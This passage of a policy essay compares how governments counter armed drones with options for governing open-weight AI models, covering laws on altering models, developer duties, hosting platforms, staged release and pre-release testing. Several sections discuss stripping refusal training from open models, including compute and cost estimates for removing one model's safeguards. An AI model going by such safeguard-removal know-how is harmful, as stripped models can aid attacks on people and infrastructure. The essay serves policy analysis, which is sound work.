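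Nobody tried Russell's plan, and he never expected it to stop small numbers of drones, so the attacks in Mexico and Colombia don't refute it. Customer checks might work best against the bulk buying that worried him. A seller who had to look into unusual quantities might have noticed the Islamic State supplier who repeated one order 12 times in a day, but a cartel that sends 12 people to 12 shops would be much harder to spot. Geofencing would do little against a swarm whose builders wrote their own flight software, which they would probably have to do anyway to make it attack without pilots.

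### Stopping drones in flight

Defenders can detect a drone by its radio signals or with radar, then jam it, shoot it down or catch it in a net. Unlike the rules above, these defenses don't require the attacker to obey. But Paterson and Khalil explain that each method has gaps. Radio detectors can struggle with modified or homemade drones, and radar may miss small ones. A well-protected site needs several systems, and someone has to buy, maintain and constantly watch all of them.

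Counter-drone equipment is cheap compared with conventional air defence, but each system protects only a small area. An attacker needs only one drone and can choose where to strike. If each system covered everything within two kilometres, a hypothetical but generous range, it would protect about 12.6 square kilometres. The Mexican state of Michoacán, where many of the attacks happen, covers roughly 58,600 square kilometres, so protecting all of it would take more than 4,600 systems, even if their coverage fitted together without overlapping.

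Governments therefore protect a few important sites. In August 2024 the Mexican army said it was acquiring anti-drone systems, according to ABC News' *Mexican army acknowledges some of its soldiers have been killed*. Two years later, experts told Rodríguez that Mexico had no technology for bringing drones down. This must be an exaggeration, because Brookings shows a special anti-drone battalion demonstrating its equipment in February 2026. The battalion was to protect venues for that summer's football World Cup. Its equipment may have worked well there without helping villagers in Michoacán.

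The cartels mostly attack people who have no anti-drone equipment. According to Small Wars Journal, NCITE found that they usually targeted civilians, local self-defence forces and rival groups, and attacked police and soldiers less often. In October 2025 the Jalisco cartel also flew an ordinary drone with a crude bomb into the state prosecutor's heavily protected compound in Tijuana. Nobody died, and it isn't clear whether the compound had any defence against drones.

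In September 2026 American and Mexican forces carried out a joint anti-drone operation, Águila Alta ("High Eagle"), around Tijuana and San Diego (Vicenteño, 2026, *México y EU llevan a cabo operativo antidrones en la frontera*). The US military's Northern Command praised Mexico's efforts. But the operation targeted drones that criminals use to watch the authorities, according to SinEmbargo's *Comando Norte aplaude esfuerzos de México contra drones del narco* (2026). Drone attacks have been concentrated in Michoacán and Guerrero, far from the border. In late August Northern Command had announced the downing of three cartel drones at the border. Its commander had told Congress in 2024 that about 1,000 drones crossed from Mexico every month. Other interceptions may have gone unannounced, but three is a very small share of that traffic.

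Attackers also adapt. The Jalisco cartel has experimented with controlling drones through a fibre-optic cable, which leaves no radio link to jam. A drone that crashes into its target doesn't fly back, so nobody can follow it to the pilot. Paterson and Khalil add that attackers could use frequencies the authorities don't want to jam, such as those used by the emergency services.

Defending against drones can also cause harm, especially in cities. In February 2026, a US military test of an anti-drone laser near El Paso stopped civilian air traffic for hours. Jamming can interfere with aircraft, and a drone shot down over a crowd falls on the people below. Brookings prefers capturing drones, which also preserves evidence, but considers it the most difficult and expensive method. Australia forbids even possessing a jammer, with narrow exceptions, so police there can use most electronic defences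 only in unusual circumstances.

Until recently, American law posed a similar problem. GAO found in a separate review of drones near airports that the authorities expected local police to respond first to an incident, but only some federal agencies could legally use counter-drone technology. It recommended that Congress consider changing the law. The Safer Skies Act of December 2025 made a broader change, letting state and local police take down drones that threaten certain sites. This closed a gap, since a federal team may be hours away when a drone appears over a stadium. But police forces still need equipment and training, and there seems to be no published evaluation of how they have used the new power.

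### Careless pilots and determined attackers

The ACLU objects that these measures burden the wrong people. Stanley argues that people who fly drones with bad intent are extremely rare in the United States, and that illegal flights almost always come from pilots who are "clueless and careless". Security officials told him that they could resolve nearly all such cases by finding the pilot and talking to them. He also writes that the import ban could price ordinary people out of flying, and that police have gained the power to destroy drones without adequate checks.

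The officials' account is biased toward careless pilots, because they are easier to find. Nobody spoke to the pilots who flew over the military bases in 2024, for instance. But the account fits the rest of the evidence fairly well. Remote ID and geo-awareness work on people who leave their drones unaltered, and section 363 deters people who would mind a fine. The rules are still useful, because a careless pilot can bring down a helicopter. And if most strange drones turn out to belong to hobbyists who can explain themselves, the police have more time to investigate the rest.

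Most of the measures that worked against determined attackers weren't specific to drones. In Western countries, several plotters were stopped while gathering explosives or building weapons. The Islamic State's campaign collapsed as the group lost territory, workshops and commanders. Mexico's decree is also aimed at determined attackers, and might work against some of them if prosecutors used it. Counter-drone systems can stop any attacker, but only at the places that have them.

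Stanley's strongest example of abuse is from early 2026, when the Trump administration treated any flight over moving immigration-enforcement vehicles as a violation of national defence airspace, like flying over a military base. Someone filming an arrest could lose their drone and face punishment. Stanley also cites a Texas case in which grounding the drone would have protected only a polluter. An amateur photographer's drone pictures revealed that a slaughterhouse was releasing pigs' blood into a waterway, which led to criminal charges over the pollution.

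Meanwhile, the police are flying more drones themselves. At least 1,500 American departments have them, and one trade association puts the number at 6,000 or more. Stanley wants the public to be able to look up who is operating a government or company drone overhead, what it carries and why it is there. The ACLU's objection is therefore to letting only the police identify other people's drones, not to identification itself. One officer told a conference that Remote ID was "a huge problem" because criminals could use it to recognise police drones.

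Parts of the objection apply mainly to the United States. Where armed drones are rare, letting police destroy any suspicious drone will mostly affect innocent pilots, however careful the police are. If one illegal flight in 10,000 were an attack, an officer who brought down every illegal drone would destroy 9,999 others for each attack stopped. In parts of Michoacán or Catatumbo, a much larger share of unfamiliar drones may be carrying explosives, and people there have more reason to complain that nobody is shooting the drones down.

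## Which of the measures used on drones could work for open-weight models?

Governments have tried to control armed drones by regulating pilots, makers and sellers, and by defending the places that drones attack. Each of these measures has a rough counterpart for open-weight models. Defence may carry over best, because a software patch can be copied as easily as a model. Laws against altering a model cover sexual images but little else, and rules for developers mostly require testing and documentation rather than limiting what they release.

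### The person who alters the model

The United States punishes people for flying an armed drone, while Mexico also punishes them for adapting one. For text models, the law mostly follows the American approach and punishes only misuse. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, tells prosecutors to give priority to cases in which people use AI to break into computers, but it doesn't mention altering a model. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that an American start-up launched a version of GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards. This was less than three weeks after Z.ai announced the original. The start-up advertises openly, so it presumably sees little risk of prosecution.

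The UK has passed a law that makes it a crime to adapt an AI model for creating child sexual abuse images. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, anyone who makes or adapts "a thing" for creating such images, or possesses or supplies one, can go to prison for up to five years. The definition includes programs, electronic information and services, so it covers a model file. Creating or possessing the images was already illegal, but the models were not, according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The published text of the Act marks the relevant section as not yet in force.

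The offence depends on what someone made or adapted the model for. A model trained on pictures of one child is an easy case. A general image model whose owner has removed all its filters is harder, because it will produce abuse images as well as other images. The UK government says the offence targets offenders who optimise models specifically for abuse images and won't punish developers whose models other people misuse.

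Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes a broader rule in the EU, a new ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems that companies offer for this purpose and systems they offer without reasonable measures to prevent it. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Someone who removed an image model's safeguards and sold it as an app in the EU would seem to break the second part of the rule, whatever they intended. The original developer's obligations are less clear. If "reasonable" measures have to withstand deliberate attempts to remove them, few open-weight image models would comply.

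Neither law deals with a text model that has stopped refusing questions about explosives or hacking. The European Commission (2025) came closest in its July guidelines on general-purpose models. Under the EU's AI Act, a model's "provider" has duties such as documenting the model and, if it is among the most capable, assessing and reducing its risks. Someone who alters another company's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission suggests counting a change as significant if it took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

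Removing a model's safeguards comes nowhere near that line. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, a third is about 3.3 × 10^24. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token of text, so fine-tuning 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes about

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^7 ≈ 4 × 10^18 operations.

That is roughly a millionth of the amount needed. To reach the threshold, the person would have to fine-tune the model on about 8 trillion tokens.

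Even an unusually large job falls far short of the threshold. Anthropic needed about 2,200 hours of processor time to remove GLM-5.3's refusals. If each processor performed 10^15 operations a second, a round figure for a fast chip, the total was about 8 × 10^21 operations. People who can't find out or estimate how much computing was used to train the original model use a fixed threshold instead, which for models with systemic risk is also 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Anthropic's job would be about a four-hundredth of that.

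The one-third threshold serves its main purpose of sparing businesses that adapt models from duties meant for developers. The European Commission acknowledged that few modifications would meet it at first. But the threshold measures effort, and removing a model's safeguards takes very little effort and changes its behaviour greatly. A court might still decide that removing a dangerous model's refusals significantly changes its systemic risk, because the threshold is only indicative and the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the guidelines are not legally binding.

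Under a test based on a model's behaviour, a company could take on a developer's duties without knowing it, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident. The Act also applies only to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which may exclude a hobbyist who uploads, for free, a model with its safeguards removed.

Developers can use their licences to ban people from removing safeguards. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) says that one well-known version of Meta's Llama with its safeguards removed plausibly violated Meta's licence. But to enforce a licence, the developer has to find the person who broke it and go to court. The EU's guidelines on its AI Act may also discourage such bans, because a model qualifies for the Act's open-source exemptions only if its licence lets anyone alter it freely. The guidelines allow proportionate safety restrictions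 on how people use a model, but they don't clearly allow restrictions on how people alter it.

| Rule | What it covers | Does it cover removing a text model's refusals? |
|---|---|---|
| UK offence | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying something for creating child abuse images | Not usually |
| EU ban | Systems made for abuse images or sexual images without consent, or lacking reasonable safeguards against them | No |
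| EU provider duties | Alterations that take more than a third of the original training compute | Almost never |
| Developer's licence | Whatever the developer forbids | Sometimes |

A general offence of removing a model's safeguards would let police act before anyone came to harm. It would also apply to researchers and security testers unless lawmakers exempted them. Such exemptions are possible, since the UK law allows ministers to authorise organisations to possess abuse-image generators for testing. The UK government says related measures will let organisations check whether models have protections against extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images.

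Enforcement would be harder. Mexico's penalties for adapting drones have reportedly gone unused, and a drone workshop is easier to find than someone editing a file at home. Police would have a better chance of catching people who publish stripped models. Three accounts had made about half the repackaged copies on Hugging Face by early 2026, so making it an offence to supply stripped models might stop a few people who produce many of the copies. This would work only if they lived somewhere that enforced the law, and others could eventually replace them.

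### The developer

The main American measures on advanced AI don't require developers to make safeguards that last. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report when they release a new model and normally must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places similar duties on large developers and gives them 72 hours to report an incident.

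Both laws apply to open-weight and closed models. Neither bans open release, and neither appears to require developers to test whether someone could remove a model's safeguards. The duty to report incidents works better for closed models, because developers can report misuse of downloaded copies only if others tell them about it.

These state laws may not survive in their present form. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a draft bill from June that would stop states for three years from regulating how companies build AI systems, and would instead put binding federal requirements on the largest developers.

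The executive order of 2 June relies on developers' cooperation. It directs officials to develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the head of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise a compulsory licence for publishing a model.

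An early review is especially valuable for an open-weight model because the developer cannot correct a mistake after release. But a developer can refuse the review, or take part and then publish the weights whatever the reviewers found. The tests also cover only hacking, so they could miss biological dangers. Chinese developers would probably be reluctant to hand an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency.

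The EU's AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and requires its provider to test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but only those below this threshold. The European Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

Under the EU's guidelines, a developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk category because it isn't among the most capable, but not that its safeguards make it safe enough to leave the category. Refusal training therefore doesn't exempt a developer from the stricter rules. This approach suits open-weight models particularly well, since users may be able to remove that training.

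The rules also apply to foreign developers that offer models in the EU. A developer can avoid them by clearly excluding the EU market. If it does, a company that builds the model into a product there takes on the duties. Regulators can therefore hold someone responsible for commercial products, but the rules don't stop a person in Europe from downloading a copy of the model from elsewhere.

Russell's idea of a kill switch for drones also has an AI counterpart. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the US Department of Homeland Security order companies to suspend or slow their most advanced models, and would require companies to keep the technical ability to do so, according to *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. A company can suspend or slow a model running on its own computers, but not copies running on other people's. A duty that covered only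 the developer's own service would therefore not affect downloaded models, while one that covered every copy would prevent any company subject to it from publishing the weights of its most advanced models.

Requiring a licence to publish weights might also conflict with the US Constitution's protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections. Drone rules raised fewer free-speech concerns because flying a drone isn't publishing, though filming with one can be a form of expression.

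### Hosting platforms and inference providers

Hosting platforms and inference providers can refuse business, as drone sellers can, but the law requires fairly little of them. Under the EU's guidelines, the provider of a model is the developer that uploads it, not the website that hosts the file. Hugging Face therefore doesn't take on a developer's duties by offering a model for download.

The UK's new offence protects a host that didn't know a user's file was an abuse-image generator, as long as it removes the file promptly once it finds out. This rule works for files with an obvious illegal purpose. It would do little to limit text models with their safeguards removed in general, because a complaint about a legal file gives the host no legal reason to delete it.

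Inference providers have less protection under the same law. The offence covers services, and the exemption for hosts applies only to storing information that a user supplied. A company that knowingly ran an abuse-image model for its customers could therefore commit the offence. A company that had no cause to suspect what the model was would have a defence.

Hadley wants inference providers to make proportionate checks on customers who run models without safeguards at scale. Tse and colleagues similarly regard identity checks and monitoring by platforms and other downstream companies as the main controls left after release. They warn that restrictions on an original model often disappear when someone uploads an altered version. A platform could copy the restrictions over automatically, but only if it knew which model the new file came from. Researchers have methods for identifying the original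 model, but people can defeat them with some effort.

Like Russell's customer checks for drones, these measures would work best against large operations, which have to rent hardware, and not against a person running a small model on a laptop. But large operators could move to a country with laxer rules and still serve customers elsewhere over the internet.

Checks could also weaken one of the main reasons for using open-weight models, which is to keep sensitive data away from other companies. If a provider had to read its customers' conversations, many hospitals and law firms could not use its service. Checking who rents the servers is much less intrusive, but it provides far less information about how the models are used.

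### Preparing before open models catch up

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, argued in 2025 that governments can't rely on stopping dangerous AI abilities from spreading. Building a model with any given ability costs less each year, so what only a few companies can do now will eventually be possible for many. Toner called the time in between an "adaptation buffer". When a leading model first shows a dangerous ability, a government can treat this as a warning and use the buffer to prepare.

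The gap between open and closed models has probably shrunk. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that open models were about 5 to 22 months behind closed ones, depending on the task. In December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, on a different measure. If defenders took 30 days to find a flaw and write a patch, and organisations took another 60 to install it, three days would be left. If the developer of the closed model also gave defenders access 30 days before its public release, 33 days would be left.

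The executive order is partly designed to use this time. It creates a clearinghouse where AI companies and critical infrastructure operators can coordinate their search for software flaws and get patches to the organisations that need them. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including advanced models where appropriate.

Defenders are better off against misused open-weight models than they were against armed drones. Each counter-drone system guards only a small area, whereas a single software patch can protect every computer that installs it, whichever model the attacker uses and whether or not anyone has removed its safeguards. Patches, like the models, are also easy to copy and distribute.

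But somebody has to install each patch, and many victims of the AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 had apparently neglected basic security. Some organisations can't update their systems easily. A hospital, for example, may be unable to switch off a machine for an update, and the manufacturer may no longer support it.

Biology is harder still. In a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that models might help people weaponise viruses quickly, whereas defences would take several years to build in the best case. If he is right, three months' notice would be of little use, and governments would have to prepare before any model could give such help, starting, for example, with checks on DNA orders.

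Governments can also fail to act on a warning in time. Mexico had about four years between the Islamic State's bombing videos and the surge in drone attacks in Mexico, but its army was still acquiring anti-drone equipment in August 2024.

### The case for testing removal first

Hadley wants developers of the most capable open-weight models to try removing the safeguards themselves before release and to publish the results. If they succeed and the model is highly capable, a controlled release or no release may be the proportionate response. Hadley supports open models in general and considers them one of the most valuable developments in AI.

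The case for testing a model before its release is strong because testing is cheap and a release can't be undone. Anthropic spent only about $4,400 on computing to remove GLM-5.3's safeguards. The model's developer, Z.ai, helped write the framework in which Tse and colleagues call such testing necessary before open release. They also want developers to repeat the affected tests after any important change, such as new training data or a new ability to use tools.

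The history of DJI's no-fly zones also supports Hadley's argument, since DJI couldn't recall the older firmware that let owners avoid its fix. A developer that learns before release how easily its model's safeguards can be removed can still decide what to publish.

Any capable open-weight model would currently fail a test of whether its safeguards can be removed, because researchers have removed them from models of every size, up to and beyond a trillion parameters. A rule against releasing capable models that fail would therefore be a limit on capability in practice. The test would still show what a model can do without safeguards and how much removing them costs, and it would reward any developer that found a lasting defence. But if a government wants to limit the capability of open-weight models, it should choose the limit openly instead of setting it indirectly through this test.

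Amodei also wants testing, which he would make compulsory for all sufficiently capable models, whether open-weight or closed. He opposes a ban on open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) lists his other proposals as tighter controls on advanced chips going to authoritarian governments and a crackdown on large-scale distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

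Critics doubt that open models would do well under this approach. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) objects that Anthropic wants to ban "everything that makes them good". Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect large companies from competitors. This suspicion can be reasonable, since some supporters of the American restrictions on DJI wanted to make room for domestic manufacturers. A company's commercial interest is a good reason to have someone else run the safety tests, though it doesn't make the company's safety claims false.

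Foreign developers are a more serious problem for any national rule. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes China as dominating open-weight models. If the United States restricted its own developers, American users, including criminals, could download Chinese models instead. Chip controls are an attempt to get round this, because developers have to buy and ship chips, as armed groups do with drones. But Chinese companies released GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 after the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China for years.

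Chinese developers may be willing to take some precautions anyway. Besides Z.ai's part in the framework, Moonshot accepted a lower hacking score when it filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. According to Tse and colleagues, a Chinese national standards committee has also called for clearer rules on prohibited uses of open models. These steps are voluntary, and the protection they offer is limited, since other people removed GLM-5.3's safeguards within days of its release.

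### The case for monitoring

The 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act if the evidence changed.

Many companies now present open weights as good for security. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, compares them to open-source software, which began as a challenge to closed development and now supports most of the internet. The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). They included OpenAI, which Axios had described on 22 July as united with Anthropic against open models. The signatories argue that closed models aren't inherently safe, because people can break into or misuse them and outsiders can't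 always detect their failures. Amodei disputes their claim that open weights necessarily give defenders an advantage over attackers.

The best argument for this position is that a restriction would take away valuable uses of open-weight models. Researchers can check a developer's claims about them, people without reliable internet can use them, and small companies can build on them without depending on a competitor. Nobody has measured these benefits well. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software contributes about 2.2 per cent to national economies in the long run, but they acknowledge that evidence on open-weight AI itself is limited.

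Drone restrictions can also harm legitimate users. DJI's no-fly zones delayed fire crews, and the American import ban may hurt rescue services more than attackers. Restrictions on open weights could similarly hinder a hospital or a university while a determined criminal used a copy from abroad.

The comparison with open-source software is imperfect, though, because outsiders can't repair open-weight models as easily. Nobel and colleagues point out that most developers publish a model's weights but not its training data. Without that data, outsiders can find a flaw but often can't trace its cause or fix it at the source.

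Monitoring helps only if a government can act on what it finds. When drone attacks increased, governments could still restrict explosives, arrest suppliers and buy equipment to bring drones down. If misuse of an open-weight model increases, a government can prepare defences and restrict the next release, but it can't withdraw the model being misused. The warning may also come late, since misuse can rise sharply within a year, as drone attacks did in Mexico.

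Governments could reduce this problem by deciding in advance what evidence would justify restrictions. They might choose a score on a test of hacking ability, or a certain number of confirmed cases involving models whose safeguards had been removed. The test score would be more useful, because testers can measure it before release.

### The case for releasing in stages

Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release instead of a choice between open and closed, with a developer giving wider access as it gathers evidence that a model is safe. Tse and colleagues describe a version with three zones. Models in the green zone would be acceptable even with their safeguards removed, so developers could publish the weights. In the yellow zone, developers would release models in stages or limit access to vetted users, such as approved researchers. In the red zone, they would not release the model.

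Releasing a model in stages keeps many of the benefits of openness. Independent researchers can examine the model before everyone has it, and developers can learn from each stage while they still control the model. It also gives defenders more time. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 this way, first to selected security partners, then as a service, and only afterwards as a download.

The drone record offers some support for verifying users before they download a model. In Tampa, pilots flew far less often in zones that required a verified account than in those that required only a tap on the screen. Checking who someone is may therefore work better than asking them to promise good behaviour. The EU's guidelines allow developers to verify users before a download without losing the open-source exemptions.

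However, under those guidelines an open-source licence must also let recipients pass the model on. One approved user could then lawfully give it to people who would have failed the check. A developer can forbid this by giving up the open-source licence, but it would still have to trust everyone with a copy not to share it. DJI could keep checking pilots for as long as they used its unaltered software, whereas a developer loses that control once someone leaks or publishes a copy.

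Staged release also depends on other developers showing similar restraint. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A cautious developer might hold back a model's weights for a year, only for a rival to publish an equally capable model after three months.
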